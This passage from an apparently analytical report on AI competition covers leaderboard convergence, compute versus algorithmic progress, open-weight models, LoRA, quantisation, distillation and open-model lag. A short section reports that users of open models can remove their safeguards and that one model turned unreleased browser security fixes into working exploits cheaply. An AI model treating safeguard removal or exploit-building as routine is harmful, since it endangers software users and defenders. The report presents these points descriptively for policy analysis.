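In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) study competition over these shorter periods. They assume that developers divide their investment among capabilities such as mathematics, programming and writing, and that each tries to maximise how often its model beats its competitors' models, minus the cost of the investment. Under these assumptions, the gaps between developers disappear if further investment brings smaller and smaller gains and those who trail keep improving in proportion to how far behind they are. A trailing developer must therefore still have room to improve and be willing to pay for it. The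 developer with $1,000 may not meet these conditions, because it cannot respond to competition by spending more.

The researchers compared this with ratings from LM Arena, where users vote between two models' answers. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's rating advantage fell by 53% over the tenth-ranked model, 61% over the 20th, and 66% over the 50th. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. At a 100-point difference, the leader wins about 64% of votes. A developer that was ten points further behind in a category typically gained 4.8 more points there with its next models.

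The models continued to differ in their strengths. Google's and Meta's were relatively strong in creative writing and weaker in programming and mathematics, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's followed a different pattern. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 showed the same relative strength or weakness in every quarter.

These ratings have no upper limit in principle, so they did not have to converge. But voters may be unable to distinguish between models above a certain quality. If two models both answer an everyday question well, users have little basis for choosing between them, and the ratings move closer together even if one model is far better at week-long tasks. The companies on the leaderboard also have large and growing budgets, so the data provide little evidence about developers whose budgets stay at $1,000.

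Customers spread out as the ratings drew closer. On OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, the effective number of model developers in use rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. This measure is the number of developers with equal shares that would make traffic as concentrated as it actually was. Even so, models within 150 points of the leader handled 70% of the traffic that the researchers could match to ratings. Customers seem willing to choose among many highly rated models, but much less willing to use models rated far lower. However, OpenRouter carries only a small part of all AI use, and its customers can switch models unusually easily.

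Customers' choices also affect whether the rival can keep multiplying its budget. Frontier training runs already cost about $500 million in compute, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Companies may cut back sharply if revenue doesn't keep up. If most customers are satisfied with a fixed level of quality, the leaders will struggle to justify such budgets, and the gap in compute may shrink. But the leaders can fund each increase with revenue from the last if enough customers pay for models that handle longer tasks and make fewer errors.

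## What separates the leading developers: compute or know-how

The leading developers have far more compute than anyone else, and they also employ many of the people who know how to use it well. The source of their lead affects how long it can last, because know-how spreads when researchers change jobs or publish, whereas a competitor short of chips has to pay for more. The largest statistical study attributes the lead to compute, while Anthropic's chief science officer credits better algorithms.

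### A regression on 809 models

For *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson of MIT collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared scores on the MMLU-Pro benchmark and calculated training compute as six operations per weight per token. They then fitted

ln(y / (1 − y)) = b + β · log10(C) + δ + ν + ε

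Here y is the model's score as a fraction, corrected for lucky guesses, and C is its training compute. The left side is the log-odds, which keeps predicted scores between 0 and 100%. The constant b sets the baseline. The term δ depends on which of three periods the model came out in, ν depends on the developer, and ε is what the other terms leave unexplained for the individual model.

The fitted β is 0.79, so ten times the compute raises a score of 50% to about 69%. The other terms can also be expressed as amounts of compute. Models from the last period have a δ of 0.69 compared with those from the first, which has the same effect as multiplying compute by

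10^(0.69/0.79) ≈ 7.5

All developers shared this 7.5-fold gain, but the differences between developers are larger. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft 60.5 times as efficiently. Within the same company, even after allowing for compute and release date, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, so a company's know-how evidently doesn't guarantee that its next model will be efficient.

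Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, and 47% is specific to individual models. Compute matters much more at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute 77% of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best early model in their data, and 88% of the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best late one. The table shows how much each factor changed the log-odds between pairs of models.

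| Factor | Best model, Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model scoring at least 15%, Flan UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 | +0.1 |

By this calculation, extra compute alone would have raised the top score by more than the actual increase. GPT-4.5 scored lower than predicted from its compute, date and developer.

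### Why technique matters more below the frontier

By the study's figures, training compute grew about 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, while shared progress was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. A developer trying to set a record uses its best methods and then adds all the compute it can afford. Over two years, higher spending can increase compute by a much larger factor than research can improve efficiency.

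A developer that only wants to match an old result can use better methods to cut its costs. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold, from Google's Flan UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues suggest that small models may also be easier to improve because developers can afford to repeat the experiments.

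However, the 50-fold figure overstates Nvidia's advantage because it leaves out the compute used to train the larger model behind Minitron. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down that model and training the result on the original's outputs. Part of what the study attributes to know-how therefore comes from that earlier compute.

### How solid is the frontier result?

The study's data are weakest for the models that matter most to its main conclusion. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's size or the amount of text it learned from, so the researchers used an outside estimate that implies about 4 × 10^27 (10^27.6) FLOP. Such a run would cost about $6.5 billion at $2 per chip-hour if the chips worked at the same rate as Meta's did when training Llama 3.1 405B. That is more than the $5 billion OpenAI spent on all its research compute in 2024, of which only about $480 million went on the final runs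 of released models.

At the same prices, $480 million would buy about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If GPT-4.5 used that much, compute's contribution to the rise in log-odds would fall from 2.9 to about 2.0. Compute would still be the largest factor, but shared progress and the developer's own methods would matter too, and GPT-4.5 would no longer look so inefficient.

To address this problem, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose compute came from this source. DeepSeek-V3 is then the best late model, and compute is still the largest factor in that analysis. But they put V3's training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, which counts all 671 billion of its weights. V3 uses only 37 billion for each token, so the true figure is about 18 times lower. With that correction, compute explains only about a quarter of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to V3, though a full correction would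 also change the fitted β. The mistake probably also explains why DeepSeek, famous for its efficiency, scored only 2.3.

The study's starting point is also questionable. It treats Llama 2 as the frontier of that period, although OpenAI had released GPT-4, a far more expensive model, in March 2023. Frontier compute therefore appears to grow 5,000-fold in 19 months, whereas other estimates are about fivefold a year.

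The study also applies one value of β to models of every size. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, a tenfold increase in compute added 0.47 to the log-odds, compared with 0.79 in the full sample. OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated advantages of about tenfold and ninefold over small developers, but the estimates are so uncertain that either company could have no advantage. The study therefore provides its weakest evidence about know-how at the leading developers, where that evidence would be most useful.

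Other checks support the general pattern. The results barely changed when the researchers divided time differently or used another curve for the scores. On a mathematics benchmark, compute accounted for about three-quarters of frontier performance, although shared progress rose to 11-fold and the spread within companies to 186-fold.

The study's most important omission is reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1. It left out ten, including OpenAI's o1, because it had no data on the compute they use while answering. When it included them, it found that frontier progress depended less on training compute. Reasoning models also became more important soon after the study. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of many benchmarks has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. The change came around the time developers turned to reasoning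 and reinforcement learning.

### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind report

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that companies usually keep secret. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) was a reply to his counterpart at OpenAI, who had suggested that developers use pretraining loss to set common limits on how fast they advance. Kaplan objects that pretraining loss doesn't capture anything a model learns from reinforcement learning.

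The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports the numbers behind this objection in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss, but o1 and o3 are more capable. GPT-4.5 represents the frontier in the MIT study, though it was already behind o1, which the study left out. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, yet their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5. These gains took compute for reinforcement learning, but they did not come from a larger pretraining run.

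Kaplan writes that the recent growth in capabilities has come mostly from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took much less. He thinks one company could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run. But he says compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning all need it.

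According to backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, the 10^26 figure also covers training after pretraining. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had guessed from Mythos's price that it was about five times as large as its predecessor. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without a figure for each model.

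The answer matters for regulation, since laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to decide which models count as frontier models. If leading models need less compute, these laws could fail to cover them. Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers since June 2026.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind said it had seen no significant acceleration in its internal capability index, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026). One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. By late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, was calling AI that helps build its successors a major factor in recent gains,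 according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026).

Both companies may be right about themselves, since a developer can advance by finding better methods, without a larger training run, or by using newly received chips. But neither has published a breakdown that would let outsiders compare the effects of methods and chips, and both have a stake in how governments regulate compute.

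### Small training runs and large research budgets

Kaplan's two statements can both be true if most research compute goes into finding out what works. Estimated the same way as GPT-4.5, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 81 million chip-hours and costs about $160 million. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*), enough to pay for about 55 such runs. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers.

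In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year. Anthropic's progress in algorithms therefore came while its total compute was growing faster than almost any research budget in history, even if individual training runs stayed modest.

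Research compute covers experiments, training data, training runs and the use of existing models to help with all three, as Dean and Larsen (2026) explain in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Using models this way is becoming a large expense. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, the university group with $10,000 in the first worked example could support one researcher for about four days. OpenAI pays less than the list price to run its own models, which gives its staff a further advantage over outsiders.

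Anthropic published a snapshot of its compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. EconoTimes (2026) reports in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* that AI-driven research used about 12% of the company's research and development compute in one week of July 2026, and safety work about 6%. These figures don't show what share went to final training runs. Denain and Wu's older estimates for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai suggest that this share was between a tenth and a quarter at those companies.

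Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Developers acquire know-how by using compute to test ideas, so a company with a tenth of the compute can test fewer and may fall behind in methods as well as model size. If these figures are typical, compute and know-how are hard to separate as explanations for the leading developers' advantage.

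Know-how is harder for a company to protect than compute, because a follower that learns what worked can skip the failed experiments. A large research budget therefore buys a lead in methods that may be worth a great deal for a few months, but much less once others understand the methods.

### Who deserves credit when research speeds up?

Better AI tools complicate the question further. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of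 the acceleration.

The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and drops to 1.4-fold when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers cannot check how METR arrived at its 80% figure.

Karthik Tadepalli accepts the acceleration but disputes who gets the credit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR ruled out training compute but overlooked the compute used for experiments. He uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

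progress ∝ L^0.55 · R^0.45

L is research labour, whether by people or AI, and R is research compute. Suppose AI tools make researchers K times as productive. If R stays fixed, they have more ideas and code than they can test, and progress speeds up by a factor of K^0.55. Doubling productivity therefore makes research only 1.46 times as fast.

The company then has a reason to buy more compute. The extra progress from one more unit of research compute, R, is proportional to (K · L / R)^0.55. When K doubles, each unit becomes more valuable, and it is worth buying more until R has also doubled, which makes progress twice as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. If this split applies to METR's 80%, AI assistance caused 44% of the acceleration and research compute 36%.

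The calculation assumes that each extra unit of compute costs the same. In practice, chips are scarce, and a company may have to divert them from serving customers or from its next training run. If the cost rises steeply as the company adds compute, it buys less, and AI's share of the credit is larger. Tadepalli calculates that this share would reach 80% only if the cost of extra compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. He also notes that developers spend more on research compute than on staff, so the true weight on labour may be below 0.55.

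The exponents are assumptions that nobody has measured for Anthropic. However, in a July note, METR (2026) guesses that researchers would need to become about 3.5 times as productive for research as a whole to go twice as fast. Greenblatt's formula gives a similar result when compute is fixed, since 3.5^0.55 is almost exactly 2.

METR and Tadepalli disagree partly about what counts as a cause. Without AI tools, the company would have had less reason to buy the extra compute, so METR could reasonably credit the tools with the effects of that compute. But a competitor with the same tools and no way to get more chips would see only the smaller gain. Tadepalli's way of dividing the credit is more useful for that competitor, and for a government considering limits on research compute.

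### Three, six or sixty times a year

Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year. All of them track how quickly the compute needed for a fixed result falls, but they are based on different results and models. The last column shows how long a hundredfold fall in compute would take at each rate.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Time for a hundredfold fall |
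|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Compute for a given pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 4.2 years |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers on MMLU-Pro | about 3.5 times | 3.7 years |
| Epoch AI's index | Compute for a given capability among frontier models | 6 times | 2.6 years |
| MIRI, median | Lowest compute yet for a given benchmark score, 2023–2025 | 16 times | 1.7 years |
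| MIRI, weighted average | The same | 60 times | 1.1 years |

The lowest estimate, by Ho and colleagues, covers only pretraining and is based on how well models predict text. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a similar figure, about 3.5-fold, from the length of tasks that models can complete. The rate for the MIT study spreads its 7.5-fold gain over the roughly 19 months between the midpoints of its first and last periods. It excludes techniques that only one developer had.

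The sixfold estimate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so the paper links many of them, using models tested on several, to place every model on one scale. Epoch AI then separated the rise on that scale into the part due to compute and the part due to better software. This estimate is higher than those based on loss partly because capability scores include some benefits of later training that loss leaves out.

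The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing result falls. For each level of capability, it tracks the models that reached that level with record-low compute. The median rate of decline across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgment was about 60-fold.

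The first model to reach a new level of capability is often inefficient, because its developer cares more about reaching it than about cost. A LessWrong commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that two such models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, drive the result. Their developers are thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for weaker methods. If so, the later fall in the compute needed to match them partly reflects how inefficient those two models were. The median is less sensitive to such cases. The post's author forecast 20-fold progress for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

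The same contrast appears in the MIT data, where shared methods improved 7.5-fold, while the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold among major developers and by a factor of thousands among all developers. Picking the model that needs the least compute at each date selects the best developer and its luckiest result, so the measured fall is much faster than an average would be.

Most estimates also assume that every developer has equally good software at any given time, which the MIT study contradicts. Epoch AI cites an analysis showing that this assumption could make one published growth rate up to nine times too high. Epoch AI's own best guess, which tries to include all stages of training, is that efficiency grows tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch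 AI finds that hard to explain by changes in design alone.

For very small models the gains look slower, as Karpathy's figure of 2.5-fold a year for a GPT-2-grade model suggests.

A leader planning its next record should therefore expect rates closer to the lower ones, while a company trying to match last year's best model may benefit from the higher ones. In the earlier example, a hundredfold gap in budgets meant a delay of two to four and a half years, but at MIRI's rates the delay would be less than two years. Such fast rates may depend on help from the leaders, because a follower can train on text generated by a stronger model, and estimates of the follower's compute usually leave out the compute used for the stronger model.

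## Open-weight models and distillation: capability without the cost of training

DeepSeek spent about $5.6 million on V3's final training run, and anyone can download the model for free. A university or small company that could never afford such a run can still have a strong model of its own. Pilz and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them.

An open-weight model usually comes without everything needed to rebuild it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable releases, and none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Users can run and change such a model, but they depend on its developer for the next one.

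### Adapting a model by training a few added weights

A downloaded model often needs further training on the user's own examples. Updating every weight takes a lot of memory because the training software stores several extra numbers for each one. A common set-up uses 16 bytes per weight, so a model with 7 billion weights needs about 112 gigabytes, which is more than most single chips have.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. A layer's weights form a table W, and the adapted layer uses

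W′ = W + B·A

B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. Their product has the same shape as W but contains far fewer independent numbers. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 8 columns while A has 8 rows. The counts are then

W: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights

B and A: 4,096 × 8 + 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 weights

With LoRA at a rank of 8, a user can train 256 times fewer weights. The rank limits how complicated the change to the model can be, so LoRA works when a new task needs only a fairly simple adjustment. The full model must still fit in memory, but LoRA removes almost all the extra numbers normally stored for training. For GPT-3, the Microsoft team cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes and stored each adaptation in a file of about 35 megabytes.

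Biderman and colleagues found in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) that LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, fell well short of full fine-tuning in programming and mathematics, though the model kept more of its other skills.

### Fitting a model onto smaller chips

Users can also compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantisation. The table shows the memory that the weights alone take up. Gemma 4 31B is a Google model, and Kimi K3 comes from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its 2.8 trillion weights made it by far the largest open-weight model in July 2026, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

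| Model | Weights | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 62 GB | 31 GB | 16 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so it can run the Google model comfortably only at 4 bits. A server with eight H200 chips has about 1,130 gigabytes, which is too little for Kimi K3 even at 4 bits. Using only some of the weights for each token doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the next token may need any of the others.

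Moderate compression seems to reduce a model's quality only slightly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested an 8-bit version of Z.ai's model for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and reproduced the scores Z.ai had reported on two benchmarks. Compressing to 4 bits usually reduces quality more.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the practical lag may be longer, since developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. In September 2026, Mozilla compared models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The best model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one graphics chip scored 23 points below. In *How far behind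 is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) put GLM-5.2 only nine points behind the leading closed model on a similar version of the index in June. Owners of a single card can therefore run a useful model, but one well short of the best that developers publish.

### Distillation and its early bargains

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. If the teacher's weights are available, the student can learn from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. Training then minimises

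−Σ p(w) · ln q(w)

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w and q(w) is the student's. If the teacher gives "fresh" 60%, "good" 30% and "stale" 10%, the student learns about all three words from one example. A company that sells access to a closed model usually returns only the text. The student then sees one word at each position and learns from it as it would from any other text, except that a stronger model wrote the text.

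In March 2023, Taori and colleagues at Stanford used this method to make Alpaca. They paid OpenAI less than $500 to have one of its models write 52,000 instructions and answers, then spent less than $100 training the smallest of Meta's LLaMA models on them. In a blind comparison by five of the students involved, Alpaca won 90 times and OpenAI's model won 89 times.

Almost all of Alpaca's capability came from models whose development the $600 did not cover. Meta had used about 82,000 chip-hours to train the underlying model, worth around $165,000 at $2 an hour, and OpenAI had paid to develop the teacher model. The $600 also excluded the researchers' time and the cost of running Alpaca. Stanford soon took its public demonstration down, partly because hosting it was expensive.

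Later tests showed that such copies had learned the original model's style more than its abilities. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the copies' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge and skill that the training answers did not cover well, the copies closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT. Starting from a stronger base model improved the copies, but training on more of ChatGPT's answers hardly helped.

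Since then, distillation has worked better for problems with long worked solutions. DeepSeek trained an open model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning generated by its R1 model. The distilled model solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%. A model of the same size trained directly with reinforcement learning reached only 47%. However, the distilled model started from a capable base model, in line with the 2023 findings, and mathematics is the subject R1's training suited best.

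### Measuring the lag in months

The usual measure of how far open models trail closed ones is how long ago a closed model was equally good. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days between the release of the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score and the day the open model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind on December 1.

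An open model's lag is smallest on release day and grows by one day every day until a better open model appears. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Its predecessor, K3, started 95 days behind in late July and was the company's best open model for about 100 days. If no other open model overtook it, the lag reached 195 days before the successor came out and averaged 145 days, or almost five months.

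Epoch AI avoids this problem by taking the best open model available on each day of a period and averaging the lags behind closed models. Its scores have margins of error, so it counts an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. By this standard, the lag averaged four months from January to May 2026. It would average six months if the open model's estimated score had to be higher than the closed model's.

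The estimated lag can depend more on the choice of tests than on the choice of dates. DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro model about two months behind, while CAISI measured eight months. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty, and treats the chance of success as depending on the difference between them. V4 scored 96% on one set of mathematics problems, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On an unpublished test of translating software into other programming languages, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

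Open models may do worse on unpublished tests because their developers work harder to raise scores on the public ones. CAISI is part of a government that sees DeepSeek as a rival, but it chose its tests before it had the results. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found that open models lag further on private tests (8 to 10 months) than on public ones (4 to 6 months). Closed laboratories may also have better models that they have not released, which would make all these estimates too low.

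### Has the lag changed?

Open models were much weaker than closed ones in 2023. SemiAnalysis scores Meta's Llama 2 at 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo at 75.7 on a composite scale where the best result of the period is 100. By December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 was within two points of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The 17-benchmark analysis also finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

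| Measurement | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | best on each day | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | best on each day | 4 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Raschka, November 4, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months |
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

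So the lag was slightly longer in early 2026 than in the years before, and may have shortened since. But the later figures come from different tests, and each new release moves them by months. On Raschka's measure, which uses one scale throughout, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024 and R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, so the 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro are not much of a change.

Forecasts that the gap was about to close have not been accurate. In June 2026, the company Doubleword extended a trend on one index and predicted in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* that the lag would reach zero on 3 December. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date. Doubleword's average over 18 measures was more accurate, since it had stayed almost flat at just under five months.

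We can't tell from a steady lag in months whether the difference matters. Fogelson and colleagues argue that the gap can disappear on a measure with an upper limit but persist on one without.

### Who can use the published capability

Published weights give users independence as well as a strong model. A hospital can keep its records on its own machines, and no supplier can withdraw a model the hospital has already downloaded. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph cassava leaves and get a diagnosis from a model on their phones, without a network connection.

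Dangerous capabilities spread the same way. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models in computer security by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. By October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag at 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Because people who run an open model themselves can remove its safeguards, as CAISI notes, the months before open models catch up are the critical period for defenders.

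General benchmarks can understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on the hardest cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a test in which models tried to exploit 41 flaws in a browser component. The strongest closed models took full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. However, K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts.

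Running the largest models takes hardware that most users don't own. At 4 bits, Kimi K3 would need two of the eight-chip servers described above. At $2 per chip-hour, they would cost about

16 × $2 × 8,760 hours ≈ $280,000 a year

whether their owner asks ten questions a day or ten thousand. Among about 1,400 developers in Mozilla's survey, 27% named infrastructure or compute costs as a challenge with open models, more than named any other. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Projects using open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than those using closed ones. The rate rose only from 53% at small companies to 57% at large ones, according to Business Standard (2026), so money alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. Mozilla blames immature tools.

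### Why the supply could shrink

Every new open model needs a developer that can pay for training and chooses to give the result away. Epoch AI lists the training compute of Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, as 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. At DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation, the final run would cost about $10 million, and the experiments behind it probably cost several times more. K2.5's scores are too close to those of OpenAI's GPT-5, released almost six months earlier, to tell the two apart reliably, though GPT-5 is thought to have used about ten times the compute. Open developers need less money than the leaders, but far more than a university department has.

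Developers also change their minds about publishing weights. Meta, whose Llama models once led the field, released Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing its weights. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but kept Qwen 3.6 Plus closed. Other companies moved toward openness. Thinking Machines, an American company, published a model with 975 billion weights in July (Tunguz, 2026), and Amazon followed with Ergo in December. Mozilla reports that Washington debated banning open models during the summer and decided against it.

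Access to the leaders' outputs is less secure. In September 2026, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). American companies have asked the authorities for help, and China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that companies may be able to block direct collection fairly easily but will struggle to stop rivals from buying conversations from third parties.

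Opinions differ on whether to try to stop distillation. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, argues that Washington cannot defend American companies for training on the world's writing and then call it an attack when Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models. Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, would do nothing and has suggested that American developers distil too, according to Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026). The leading developers can answer that they pay for the discoveries, and that investors may fund fewer of them if followers can copy each result within months.

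It is hard to say how much longer the lag would be without distillation. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). That suggests distillation speeds progress, but a company's pace also depends on its chips and staff. Restricting distillation would probably hurt small developers most, since they can least afford to produce their own training examples.

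### Who profits from an open model

Users gain most directly. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found V4 cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. In Mozilla's survey, 30% of the developers who chose open models gave lower cost as their main reason, and 28% gave privacy.

The makers earn much less than the use of their models would suggest. On one platform between May and September 2025, open models handled about 20% of the activity but brought in 4% of the revenue. If activity is measured in tokens, as the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports, closed models earned

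(96% / 80%) / (4% / 20%) = 6

times as much per token. Even that 4% did not all go to the makers, because other companies can host the same weights and charge for them.

Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, and runs at a heavy loss. Investors have been willing to cover such losses. The company was worth $7 billion when it listed its shares in January 2026 and about $65 billion in mid-July. Its revenue has doubled every year since 2022, so their investment may pay off, but a fall in the share price could quickly end the supply of free models.

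Cloud companies can sell an open model without having paid to train it. They can also keep their servers busy by pooling demand from many customers, which a single hospital or bank cannot do. But any host can offer the same weights, so competition should keep profits low unless a company has cheaper chips or better software than its rivals. Competition should also limit what the model's developer can charge. DeepSeek raised its output prices 2.3- to 4.6-fold in August 2026, and customers who objected could in principle switch to another host offering the same model.

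Amazon is in the strongest position because it makes an open model and also rents out chips that can run one. It can spend money on training to attract cloud customers, so the model itself doesn't need to make money. Companies like Amazon may be a more reliable source of free models than loss-making start-ups, but they already own much of the hardware and would then control the supply of models too.

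## Paying by the token: falling prices, larger bills and uneven adoption

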